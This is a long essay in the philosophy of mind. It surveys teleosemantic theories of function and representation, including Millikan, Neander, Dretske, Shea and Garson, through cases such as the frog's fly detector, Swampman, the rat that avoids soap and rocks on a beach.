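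Suppose someone pulls a speck of black card past the frog and it snaps. The frog has made a mistake if it is supposed to detect flies, but not if it is supposed to detect small, dark, moving things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor concludes that we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. If what the frog represents depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it as a natural fact about the frog. Millikan's argument against the quoverfly rule does not help us choose, because neither description just adds an unnecessary clause to the other.

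Neander pointed out a related problem in 1995, which arises even if the properties don't always occur together. In her example, some antelopes have an altered form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they reach richer summer pasture, eat better, resist disease and escape more predators. Selection favoured the haemoglobin because it did all these things, so all of them seem to be its function. The frog's detector also has a chain of useful effects. It responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps the frog catch them, get nutrients and survive.

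Millikan can allow that a mechanism has several purposes, each a means to the next, since she says this about the hoverfly's proximal and distal rules. Having several purposes makes it difficult to say whether the frog has misrepresented the speck of card. Millikan and Neander each give a definite answer, but they disagree.

Millikan asks what the signal from the frog's eyes must correspond to for the mechanism that uses it to do its job in the normal way. That mechanism shoots out the tongue, and its job is to feed the frog. In the past, it did this when there was food where the signal indicated. Oxygen was necessary too, but a signal represents only conditions that vary along with it, as Ryder and colleagues explain using the example of a beaver's warning slap. The frog's signal therefore means that there is frog food at a certain place and time, so the frog that snaps at the card has made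 a mistake.

Neander looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. Selection could only have favoured it for responding to things that affect it, and a frog's visual system is affected by whether an object is small, dark and moving, not by whether it is nutritious. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog that snaps at the card has seen it correctly. Her view still allows for mistakes, such as when frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

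Neander's view fits mainstream vision research, according to which animals represent the surface features of objects before anything deeper, such as whether the objects are good to eat. Millikan replies that animals must be able to represent properties that don't cause their perceptions. Otherwise, she asks, how could a tortoise think there is food in a certain direction, when it can't see whether something is nutritious?

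Millikan also argues from luck, as Ryder and colleagues report. In her example, someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief is just as useful as if the person had seen him go in. Millikan concludes that selection favours mechanisms for producing true representations, not for producing them in a particular way. This is persuasive for beliefs, but Neander's claim is about the senses, and it is less clear that a sensory representation can be true by luck in the same way.

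Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992) makes Millikan's view look stranger. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, not that something is red. Pietroski objects that these kimu would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

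Millikan replies, in part, that the story wrongly gives the whole creature a content that belongs only to one of its parts. This important qualification seems right. Avoiding snorf may well be the function of the mechanism inside the kimu, but it is hard to believe that a kimu walking towards the flag has the goal of avoiding snorf. The robot that drives past its charger to reach a green lamp is a similar case.

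Other philosophers accept that there is no definite answer for simple animals. Dennett thinks this indeterminacy is harmless, and David Papineau once held that only creatures with beliefs and desires have determinate contents. Evolutionary history does rule out many candidates, including the heart's thumping, the overkill rule and, given the assumption about natural properties, the quoverfly rule. But Millikan and Neander could agree about every event in the history of frogs and still disagree about the speck of card, because their dispute is over whether content depends on the mechanism that uses a signal or on the one that produces it.

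### A double with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson called it Swampman and denied that it has thoughts, because it has never learned anything. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984, but its lack of an evolutionary history mattered more to her. If someone asked Swampman to add two numbers, it would give the answer Davidson would have given, but on her account that answer would only coincide with the rules of addition.

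Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, shows how strange the consequences are. A man has a heart attack, and at that moment an exact double of him comes into existence. Both clutch their chests. Only the man has something wrong with him, because the double's heart isn't supposed to do anything, even though the double may also be about to die. Lalor argues that calling the double's heart defective means judging it by a standard borrowed from human beings.

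In *On Swampkinds* (2014, first published in 1996), Millikan defends this result by asking what makes a group of things worth studying together. Members of what she calls a real kind are alike for a reason, so people can learn about most of them by examining a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of genes from a common pool and natural selection keeps removing harmful changes. Humans form a real kind in the same way. Swampman and Davidson form another because they have the same inner structure, so one could infer from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent.

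Swampman does not belong to the same kind as Davidson and everyone else. He resembles other people only because he happens to resemble Davidson, so no science of human beings covers him. Millikan thinks that belief, desire and thought are historical kinds too, so Swampman has none of them. She says that if his brain made good soup for cannibals, making soup would be as much its function as thinking.

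Millikan accepts that anyone in this debate has to show that it is not just about how to use the word "thought". Her better argument is that, without a history, nothing determines what Swampman's supposed thoughts are about. He may greet Davidson's wife by name, but he might greet her sister in the same way if he saw her in the garden. To say that only the second greeting is a mistake, we need to know which circumstances count when we ask what he is disposed to recognise. It isn't obvious whether to count what he would recognise with glasses or a telescope, or whether his reactions to mechanical rabbits at Disneyland bear on what he means by "rabbit". In Davidson's case, we can look at the circumstances in which he learned to recognise things, but Swampman never learned anything. This argument is close to Boghossian's objection to ideal conditions, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks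 that Swampman's dispositions are enough to give him thoughts.

Many people still find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts, and consciousness makes this harder to accept. If a person's experiences depend only on the current state of his body, Swampman has experiences as soon as he exists. When he looks at a tomato, it presumably seems to him that something red is in front of him, and this seems to be a state that could be accurate or inaccurate. Neander and Papineau reply that a being can be conscious without having genuine representations, but that claim is surprising too.

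Millikan and Neander answer with the comparison to water and H₂O, and say that intuitions about Swampman are mistaken. Papineau argues more modestly that theories like Millikan's concern what thoughts are in the actual world, so the mere possibility of a Swampman with thoughts doesn't refute them. This defence works only as long as nothing like Swampman exists. Critics have replied that there are real cases resembling him, and the bacterium that has just acquired a useful mutation is at least a partial one. Another response is to define functions without reference to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart has a function at once. But this theory has also been heavily criticised.

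Lalor keeps the appeal to history but thinks a very short history could be enough. He imagines a double of himself coming into existence just as he is about to wave away a fly. The double's hand starts to move as his does, but it will keep moving only if there is a fly near the double too. Lalor argues that once the double is following a real fly with his eyes, the states controlling his behaviour are about that fly. He still requires a causal reason why whatever produces these states persists, but he thinks evolution is only one process that can provide it. He reports that Millikan and Neander think even learning could not start without an evolutionary history. Neander says that Swampman could at best acquire "replica-beliefs", because nothing would determine what his learning mechanisms were supposed to do.

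## How can a creature have a purpose that none of its ancestors had?

A male hoverfly is supposed to turn according to the formula because turning that way helped his ancestors reproduce. This explanation doesn't cover a person who is supposed to add 68 and 57, since nobody's ancestors reproduced by adding those numbers. If creatures could only have purposes that their ancestors had fulfilled, nobody could have the purpose of adding two numbers that no one had added before, and no animal could acquire a purpose by learning. Millikan answers that an old mechanism may have a very general purpose, from which a new, specific purpose follows in new circumstances.

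Millikan's first example, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), was the chameleon. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* (Kingsbury, 2006) sets out the reasoning. A mechanism in a chameleon's skin rearranges its pigments to match whatever the animal is sitting on, which hides it from predators. Suppose a chameleon sits on a log with a pattern of green and brown blotches that no chameleon has ever sat on, and its skin takes on the same pattern. Natural selection can't have favoured this skin pattern, because it isn't a copy of any earlier one. But selection did favour the mechanism because it matched skin to surface, and on this log only this pattern would match. The mechanism is therefore supposed to produce the pattern, and the pattern is supposed to hide the chameleon. *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* (Roloff) notes that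 real chameleons may change colour partly or entirely to signal to one another, but the example only has to illustrate the reasoning.

In Millikan's terms, what the mechanism is supposed to do on this log is an adapted function, and the pattern's purpose is a derived function. Both follow from a general purpose combined with particular circumstances, so "derived purpose" can cover both.

On Roloff's definition, a product takes on only those functions that the mechanism behind it performs by first making the product. When a honeybee finds nectar, it dances, the dance sends other bees south-east, and those bees bring back nectar. This dance is therefore for sending bees south-east and for bringing in nectar, even if no earlier dance sent bees in exactly that direction. If the mechanism behind the dance also had an unrelated function, the dance would not take it on.

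Products can also fail to serve their purpose. If the chameleon moves to a grey rock and stays green and brown, the pattern's purpose is still to hide it. Kingsbury imagines the opposite case, in which someone finds a bright green chameleon on a brown log and moves it to the grass. Its colour now hides it, but only by luck, just as the wind may turn a hoverfly the right way.

A derived purpose doesn't require learning. Millikan says that when the formula gives a turn of 130 degrees, a male hoverfly is supposed to make that turn even if no hoverfly has ever been in exactly his position.

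Some critics think derived functions are an ad hoc addition to the theory. Justin Garson, in a 2019 book that Roloff quotes, concedes that they can explain what Millikan needs them to explain. But he complains that she first denies functions to anything that isn't a reproduction of something earlier, then compensates by introducing functions "of a lesser rank". Capraru (2024) objects that the theory has two separate kinds of function, one that comes from selection and one that comes from the activity of a mechanism. Roloff, drawing on Millikan's replies to earlier critics, answers that mentioning a derived function is only a way of describing a general function together with the circumstances. The hoverfly example supports this answer, because anyone who accepts that the male is supposed to follow the formula has already accepted that he is supposed to turn 130 degrees when the formula gives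 130.

### The rat that ate soap

A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse anything that tastes the same. It will not avoid foods that only look the same or are found in the same place, or new territory it explored or new nesting material it dragged home just before it fell ill. Drawing on studies by John Garcia, Millikan concludes that rats have inherited a specialised mechanism that links illness with taste. The mechanism's proximal rule is to avoid any taste that was followed by illness. Conforming to this rule is a means of conforming to a distal rule, which is to avoid eating poison.

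Suppose that a rat eats some soap and falls ill. Millikan treats its new purpose as the conclusion of a deduction:

- A rat is supposed to avoid any taste that was followed by illness.
- This rat ate soap and then fell ill.
- Therefore, this rat is supposed to avoid the taste of soap.

The conclusion holds even if no other rat has ever fallen ill after eating soap. Unlike the hoverfly, the rat has to learn, meaning that its nervous system must undergo a lasting change before it can do what its rule requires. Millikan thinks this doesn't affect whether the rat has the purpose, because conforming to the general rule, by first learning what to avoid and then avoiding it, helped its ancestors survive.

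If the purpose follows from the rule and the illness, the rat has it whether or not it learns. A rat whose nervous system failed to change would still be supposed to avoid the taste of soap, much as a blind hoverfly is still supposed to turn. If a brain injury made a rat avoid the taste of corn, although corn had never been followed by illness, the rat would have a disposition to avoid corn without having that purpose.

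Millikan suspects that soap does not really make rats ill. If the soap was harmless and the rat had instead caught an intestinal infection, which she calls *Rattus* enteritis, the deduction still holds, because its first premise requires only that illness followed the taste, not that the soap caused it. The rat is now supposed to avoid the taste of soap, although this doesn't protect it from poison. A derived purpose can even be harmful. If the rat fell ill after eating corn, it would be supposed to avoid the taste of corn, even if corn were the only food available and the rat would starve without it.

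This is consistent with Millikan's rejection of the overkill rule. A hoverfly that darts after a pebble is responding to the image on his retina, as his proximal rule requires, and a rat that leaves the soap alone is responding to a taste, as its rule requires. Chasing pebbles never helped hoverflies and avoiding harmless food never helped rats, so neither behaviour is the animal's purpose. The rat's purpose is to avoid a taste, which happens to be useless in this case.

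Learning can therefore give an animal a purpose that does not serve the end its ability to learn evolved for. The same may be true of the robot that learned to steer by a green lamp, if training can do for the robot what evolution did for the rat.

### The dog on the bicycle

Some learning is less specialised than the rat's. In operant conditioning, an animal comes to repeat whatever behaviour has led to a reward. Many psychologists once thought that all animals learned this way, by the same principles. Millikan argues that even if they were right, learned behaviour would have biological purposes. The explanation of how such a general mechanism had helped animals would have to be very general too. It would describe how animals group stimuli and actions together, why this often enough leads them to reliable causes of reward, and how rewards are connected with their well-being. By applying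 that explanation to one animal in one situation, we could work out what the animal was trying to learn and what its learned behaviour was for.

Millikan's example is a circus poodle that rides a bicycle. None of its ancestors did anything like this, but the dog is using abilities that they also used to get food, and it is riding for the same reason. She concludes that the dog is balancing on purpose, though if it makes the audience laugh, it does so only by accident.

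Suppose, however, that the trainer feeds the dog only when people laugh. The dog may get better at making them laugh. For Millikan, whether it has the purpose of doing so depends on whether its inherited principles of learning pick out the laughter as what brings the food, or only the movements that come before it. She says these principles are "surely quite definite" but largely unknown, so she can't say whether the dog has this purpose.

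### Drug habits

This account has limits, though it might seem to give a purpose to every learned habit, since it gives one to a dog's bicycle riding and a rat's avoidance of harmless soap. Most effects of a habit, like the audience's laughter, are accidental and so are not its purpose. It is less clear what to say when the learning itself goes wrong.

Drug habits are a real example. When a behaviour has a rewarding outcome, the brain normally releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections between nerve cells that led to the behaviour. Amphetamines, alcohol and nicotine cause a large release of dopamine whether or not anything rewarding has happened, so they strengthen whatever connections led the person to take them. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (2019), Garson and Papineau accept that learning mechanisms usually produce things with derived functions, but they deny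 that a drug habit gets a function in this way, because the drug short-circuits the normal mechanism. They still think the habit has the function of getting the drug, based on a broader theory in which learning can create functions directly.

Roloff replies that the habit, too, has a derived function under Millikan's theory. In the 1984 book, Millikan requires only that a product with a derived function came about in a way that "approximates (in some undefined degree)" to the normal one. Without this allowance there could be no false beliefs, because belief-forming mechanisms don't produce them in the completely normal way. Roloff argues that the habit qualifies because dopamine strengthens connections in the drug user's brain just as it always has, and only the cause of the dopamine is unusual.

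This is a reasonable reading of Millikan, but it makes the result depend on how we state the general rule. If people are supposed to repeat whatever was followed by a release of dopamine, then a smoker is supposed to smoke. That may not be true if the rule is to repeat whatever was followed by a real reward, because the nicotine may have released the dopamine without one. The rat's case is clearer because its rule is about illness and the rat really was ill. The phrase "in some undefined degree" doesn't help, since it leaves open how badly learning can go wrong before its products have no purpose.

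The problem is that two people could agree about everything that happened in a smoker's brain and still disagree about whether the habit has a purpose. The implication that a smoker might be supposed to smoke is not in itself an objection, because a purpose need not be good for anyone.

### Meaning "plus"

People learn new ways to learn, and much of what they do comes from reasoning. Millikan argues that all this depends on a limited number of inborn mechanisms that work by a limited number of principles. She concludes that there must be general rules, which she calls *Homo sapiens* rules, that people are biologically supposed to follow. Whenever someone acts and these mechanisms are working properly, some description of the action states its purpose, even if nobody has ever done it before or it is completely self-destructive. Many other descriptions of the same action omit its purpose, as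 when a blink is described as pointing the eyelashes at the navel.

The woman in the earlier example means addition by "plus". On Millikan's account, that meaning depends on the general rules she inherited and on her experience of learning arithmetic. Other people with similar brains and schooling presumably mean the same. When she answers 115, she fails to do something she is supposed to do, even if none of her ancestors could count.

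This argument has the same form as the one about the rat, but here Millikan does not state the general rule or say which features of the woman's lessons it applies to. She thinks the rules are probably extremely abstract and that explaining why they work would involve "very deep and general principles of ontology" (principles about what sorts of things there are). She says that finding the rules is the psychologist's job.

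This is partly fair. Kripke's sceptic claimed that no fact could make it true that the woman meant plus, and Millikan has described a kind of fact that could. We don't have to know the chemistry of salt to believe that something about salt explains why it dissolves. But the woman's lessons fit quus as well as plus, so only the missing rule can determine which she meant. A rule of continuing in the most natural way would favour plus, if plus really is more natural than quus. If the rule were instead to continue as her teacher would, we would have to ask what her teacher meant. Until someone finds out what the rule is, Millikan's claim that it leads to plus will remain unproven.

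Millikan says people keep asking how she knows that we don't all mean quus. She answers that if we did, the word "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would be the right way to say so. This is a good reply to someone who worries that we might all be wrong about what we mean, but it doesn't settle which of the two functions we are all supposed to compute.

### From a general rule to an exact thought

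Kingsbury thinks that derived functions get Millikan "only part of the way" to explaining new thoughts. Suppose someone is the first person to believe that play-dough is stuck to her computer mouse. The mechanism that produced her belief has the function of producing beliefs that help satisfy her desires, so the belief also has the function of helping to satisfy them. But all her other beliefs have this function too, just as every pattern on a chameleon's skin has the function of hiding it, so something else must make this one a belief about play-dough.

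Millikan's solution is a mapping rule that pairs each possible signal with a possible state of the world. Honeybee dances follow such a rule. If two dances differ only by a rotation, the directions of the nectar they indicate differ correspondingly. A dance that no bee has performed before therefore has a definite meaning, because it has a place in the system. Beliefs form a system too. The belief that the sky is blue today and the belief that it was grey yesterday differ in colour and day, and so do the states of affairs that would make them true. Kingsbury explains that the correct mapping is whichever one accounts for how beliefs helped our ancestors survive, and that it also covers beliefs nobody has ever had.

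The difficulty is that any two sets with the same number of members can be mapped onto each other in many ways. Ryder and colleagues report Nicholas Shea's objection that this kind of correspondence is too easy to achieve to play the role Millikan gives it. Shea means this as a friendly correction, because he thinks something else can fill that role. Kingsbury accepts that there are many mappings and relies on evolutionary history to select one. But two mappings could match on every belief anyone has ever had and differ on the play-dough. To choose between them, Millikan would have to say that one contains an exception that explains nothing, as she did with the quoverfly rule, and this again relies on her assumption about natural properties.

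Garson doubts that such a system could produce really new thoughts. A bee can indicate new places by changing the angle of its dance, but it can't say anything about communism that way. Roloff replies that the bee's system is limited because its general function is limited. People may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just experienced and then collect information about it. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism is supposed to form a concept of it, even though democracy didn't exist when the mechanism evolved.

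This shows that evolution doesn't limit people to thinking about what mattered to their ancestors. But it is much easier to say what a chameleon is sitting on than what a person has just experienced. Someone who first hears about democracy while watching a vote in a parliament has also experienced a vote, a parliament and a speech. The rule "form a concept of what you have just experienced" doesn't determine which of these her new concept is about. A more general rule can cover more new cases, but it is less specific about what each one requires. Psychologists may well discover a rule that is both general and precise, but the fact that people can form new concepts doesn't show that such a rule exists.

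Kingsbury thinks useful false beliefs would undermine the connection between evolution and true belief only if some mechanism produced beliefs because they were false, without relying on other mechanisms that produced beliefs because they were true. For example, women who have given birth are said to remember less pain than they felt. If this made them more willing to have another child, selection might have favoured the false belief. Kingsbury argues that the belief would encourage them however painful childbirth really was, so neither the pain nor its absence helps to explain why the belief is useful. In her view, the belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs about pain and childbirth.

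Desires are harder, because one desire can serve a chain of ends. Kingsbury takes an example from Papineau, in which someone wants to eat something sweet. In the past, this desire led people to eat sugar, which raised their blood sugar, gave them energy and helped them to reproduce. All of these seem to be functions of the desire, yet it is a desire for something sweet, and sugar-free sweets satisfy it. Kingsbury says we should look at the mechanisms that use the desire as a representation. These are the mechanisms that make inferences and control behaviour. They combine the desire with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it, and send the person to the cafeteria for chocolate. The digestive system benefits from the sugar but doesn't use the desire as a representation.

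Fodor suspected that this reasoning is circular because Millikan works out a desire's function by first looking at what it is a desire for. Kingsbury replies that this is only a problem about how we discover the function. On Millikan's theory, a desire's function is to bring about a certain state of affairs, and history determines which one, whether or not we have another way to identify it. The same is true of hearts, whose evolutionary history we mostly have to guess from what they do now.

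The reply removes the circularity only if history makes the desire one for sweetness rather than sugar. Kingsbury's own explanation mentions beliefs about what is sweet, and the theory also has to account for the content of those beliefs. Where the desire evolved, everything sweet contained sugar, so the same meals satisfied both descriptions, as the same snaps did for the frog.

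## Can learning create purposes without help from evolution?

On Millikan's account, a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires a new purpose only because evolution had already given rats a general rule about taste and illness. Other philosophers think learning can create purposes in its own right, as natural selection does. They accept that the ability to learn evolved, but don't think a learned behaviour gets its purpose from what that ability is for.

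### The moth and the bird

Many moths can hear bats' calls. They turn away from a distant bat and dive or fly erratically when one is close. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed this behaviour in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he asked when an animal does something because of what its inner states mean. A nerve signal from the moth's ear indicates a bat and causes the dive, but it doesn't follow that the moth dives because the signal indicates a bat. Similarly, a soprano may shatter a glass by singing a word, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant.

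A doorbell rings because a visitor presses the button, and the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light because an electrician wired it that way. Dretske called the visitor's press a triggering cause and the electrician's work a structuring cause. He thought that meaning is a structuring cause of behaviour, explaining why an inner state controls one movement and not another.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, finds it tasty, and learns to peck when it is in that state. For Dretske, a peck is an action if it meets three conditions:

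- Some inner state of the bird is correlated with a feature of its environment, in this case red pellets.
- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird meets the last condition because pecking would seldom have produced food if the state had occurred at random. Through learning, the state has come to control pecking because of what it indicates, and Dretske says the state now represents red pellets.

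The moth doesn't meet these conditions, because it never had to learn to dive. Its ear and wings are connected this way because similar signals indicated bats to its ancestors, and the ones that dived tended to survive. What the signal indicates to this particular moth played no part in forming that connection. If all the bats died out and only a machine made calls like theirs, moths would still dive when they heard it. Dretske concluded that natural selection, rather than what the signal means to the moth, explains the dive.

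Dretske had earlier given a different reason for requiring learning. In his sense of "indicate", a state indicates something only if that thing is really there, so a state can't indicate falsely. To allow for error, he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. But some functions can be described in more than one way. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that is relatively free of oxygen. A bar magnet can draw them upwards instead, which kills them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Dretske saw two ways to describe the magnets' function. It could be to indicate oxygen-free sediment, in which case the bar magnet causes an error, or to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case there is no error.

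This resembles the problem of the frog and the speck of card. In 1986, Dretske suggested that a creature avoids that problem only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of signals covers everything its inner state may come to respond to. By 1988, he seems to have dropped this as a requirement for all representation, but he still thought that an animal had to learn before what its states represent could explain what it does.

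Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or a designer could make the same one. Butlin considers the reply that, without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He finds this reply unsatisfying, and indeed it only identifies the cases Dretske wanted to exclude. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* challenges a related assumption, that an inner state counts as a representation only if it isn't tied to a specific stimulus. If Ganson is right, we may need to explain even some reflexes by what an inner state represents.

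Dretske identified a real difference. The bird pecks because of something that happened to it, whereas the moth dives because of what happened to other moths. But this difference in what explains the behaviour doesn't show that innate behaviour has no purpose. The moth's dive may be for escaping bats in the same way that a male hoverfly's turn is for catching a female.

Millikan would say that the bird's pecking has a purpose because of an inherited rule for learning about food, and that the bird's experience only supplies the details. For Dretske, the experience itself gives the inner state its role. But Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, points out that in 1984 Millikan also described each performance of a rewarded behaviour as a copy of earlier ones. On that description, trial and error can give a behaviour a purpose directly, just as the copying of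 genes gives a heart its purpose.

### Behaviour that feedback keeps going

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea treats learning as one of several processes that create what he calls task functions. Producing an outcome is a task function of a system if the outcome is robust and some process has stabilised it. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A process stabilises an outcome if the system produces it now partly because of the consequences of producing it in the past.

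Shea accepts three stabilising processes. The first is natural selection, which favoured dancing in honeybees because hives that danced collected more nectar. The second is the survival of an individual organism, as when earthworms burrow and make the soil more suitable for earthworms. The third is learning from feedback. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of the book, adds that a designer's intentions can also make an outcome a task function, even if none of these processes has stabilised it.

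Suppose a crow learns to open a box by pulling a string, and keeps doing it because there is food inside. It still opens the box when someone shortens the string or turns the box round, and it uses its foot when its beak is full. Opening the box is then a robust outcome that feedback has stabilised, so it is a task function. We can establish this without knowing what crows' ability to learn evolved to do.

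Shea explains in a reply to his critics that he wants to identify which of a system's outputs count as successes. The crow does many things, such as casting a shadow on the box, but nobody would explain the shadow by saying that the crow had represented the box correctly. Stabilisation helps explain why opening the box counts as a success and casting a shadow on it does not. Robustness matters because a crow that can reach the same result in varied circumstances probably responds to information about those circumstances.

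Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states have no task functions when lightning creates him. But Shea thinks Swampman can acquire some once he has survived for a while or learned from feedback. On this point, Shea is closer to Lalor than to Millikan and Neander, who think that learning can't create purposes in a creature without an evolutionary history.

### Synapses that outlast their rivals

Garson keeps the idea that functions come from selection but drops the requirement of copying. In his generalised selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to reproduce more than its rivals within a population, or to last longer than they did ("differential retention"). In his example, a baby learns that a piercing cry attracts its father more reliably than a softer one, so the tendency to cry piercingly persists and the other fades. The function of the piercing cry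 is then to attract the father, whether or not one cry is a copy of another.

His main examples are synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals. Synapses don't have offspring, but they do compete. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one still does. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found signs of similar competition in experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most cells in one layer of a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, most of them come to respond only to the other eye, even after the cover comes off. Lack of use alone can't explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered keep the normal proportion of cells that respond to both. The active connections must therefore drive out the inactive ones.

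Garson says that a surviving synapse acquires the function of doing whatever caused it to survive, which in the kitten's case is carrying visual information. Millikan could say instead that the synapse has a derived purpose, because evolution gave the brain a general capacity to adapt in this way. Garson accepts that derived purposes exist but thinks they make this case needlessly complicated. People accept the selected-effect theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists, and allows for malfunction. Garson argues that if the theory can still do all this when it includes survival without copying, then requiring copying is arbitrary.

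### The gas leak and the rocks

If a thing can have a purpose just because its effects helped to preserve it, there may be purposes everywhere. Christopher Boorse made this objection to Larry Wright's theory in 1976. In his example, a scientist notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it released gas, so Wright's theory seems to imply that it is for releasing gas. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast-moving stream would wash away if it weren't holding up a larger one. It would be silly to say that the small rock's purpose is to hold up the larger one.

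Millikan avoids both results by requiring copying, because neither the break nor the small rock is a copy of an earlier one that did the same thing. Dretske's theory excludes them because they have no inner state that learning has recruited to control a movement. Shea counts survival as a stabilising process only for organisms. He also requires the outcome to be robust, and a broken hose does not adjust to its circumstances. Garson has given up the copying requirement, so he instead requires a thing to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and the break in the hose belonged to no such population.

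Garson found rocks on a beach harder to exclude. Waves wear away the soft ones and leave the hard ones, so hardness might seem to have the function of resisting erosion. Garson first answered that scattered rocks don't form a population, because how quickly one erodes doesn't affect the others. Neander then asked him about a heap of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves come in.

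Garson replied that each member of a population must affect many of the others, not just its neighbours. He imagined ten rocks stacked in a triangle, with four at the bottom and one at the top. Ten rocks make 45 pairs, but only 18 pairs touch. He calls the proportion of pairs that affect each other the "linkage" of the group, which here is 18 ÷ 45, or 0.4. Where several synapses compete for one muscle fibre and only one can stay, the linkage is close to 1.

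But some groups of rocks have high linkage too. Peter Schulte suggested a rockfall, and Brandon Conley a rock tumbler, in which any rock can hit any other. Schulte also proposed a solution, that a competitor harms its rivals by doing the same things that help it. A mouse that reaches a food pellet first gains by depriving another mouse of it. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and wears itself away a little in the process.

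Garson adapted this idea in a later version of his theory. The members of a population must now be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects by helping or hindering one another's use of a common resource. The rocks in a tumbler have no common resource, so their hardness has no function. Garson excludes rocks because biologists don't regard them as things that can malfunction, and he thinks a definition of function should respect how biologists use the word.

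Garson had to keep revising his definition to exclude rocks, but requiring copying doesn't completely solve the problem either. Clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Few people would say that this gives a ball bearing's smoothness a function, so Millikan's theory needs some further restriction too. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) nevertheless defends the copying requirement against Garson.

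Garson's restriction also excludes some changes that come from experience. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger if one often activates the other. Garson says that this creates no new function unless connections are also competing, because otherwise there is no selection. Learning by trial and error probably meets his conditions. An animal that spends the morning pulling levers has less time for digging, so its habits could be competing for its time.

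### The rat at the lever

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will repeatedly press a lever that sends a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. In some later experiments, hungry rats kept pressing such a lever and neglected food within reach. All four theories can be applied to a rat like this, though most of the verdicts below are inferences from the theories, not statements by their authors.

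For Dretske, the pressing is an action. When the rat pressed the lever, it felt the current, and it learned to press whenever some state of its visual system indicated the lever. *Explaining Behavior* argues that an animal desires whatever outcome rewards its behaviour in this way. The stimulation rewarded the rat, so the rat is pressing for stimulation. It would be making an error if it pressed a bolt on the wall that it mistook for the lever. Starving itself is not an error of this kind, and Dretske's account of the habit does not imply that the rat is malfunctioning.

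On Millikan's account, the rat is in the same position as the smoker. It is supposed to press the lever only if its inherited rule is about a signal in the brain rather than real rewards such as food. Either way, its learning mechanism is failing to lead it to food the way similar mechanisms led its ancestors there. The mechanism need not be damaged to fail in these abnormal conditions, where the current bypasses the senses that normally activate it. A healthy hoverfly can likewise miss a female because of the wind.

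Shea's theory gives a clearer answer about what the pressing is for. Feedback has stabilised it, and the experimenters could find out which outcome was responsible by disconnecting the wire. If the rat soon stopped pressing, the current had been sustaining the habit, not the movement of the lever. If the rat also climbed over obstacles to reach the lever and used whichever paw was free, getting the current would be a robust outcome too. It would then be a task function, and every press that delivered the current would be a success. But finding food is also a task function of the rat, because of natural selection and the rat's own survival so far. The rat is succeeding at one task and failing at the other, and Shea's two conditions give us no way to decide which matters more.

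Garson's theory also implies that the pressing is for stimulation, because stimulation is why the habit displaced the rat's other habits. He discusses a similar conflict involving cocaine. The brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex, and a learned function of pursuing cocaine to the exclusion of both. On this view, the rat's reward system performs its learned function well but fails to perform its evolved one. Elsewhere, Garson says that neuroscientists wouldn't regard self-stimulation as a function of the midbrain region where the current can produce it. These claims are compatible if the new function belongs to the habit, or to the connections that learning has changed, rather than to the whole region.

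Harriet Fagerberg regards such conflicts as a reason to reject Garson's theory. Garson answers that a theory of belief isn't wrong just because it allows someone to hold two conflicting beliefs. He adds that the traditional theory also allows conflicts. Sexual aggression in water striders, for example, may help individual males while harming their group, so selection among individuals may favour it and selection among groups may oppose it. Garson's reply is a good defence of the theory, but anyone who asks whether the rat is malfunctioning will have to say which function they mean.

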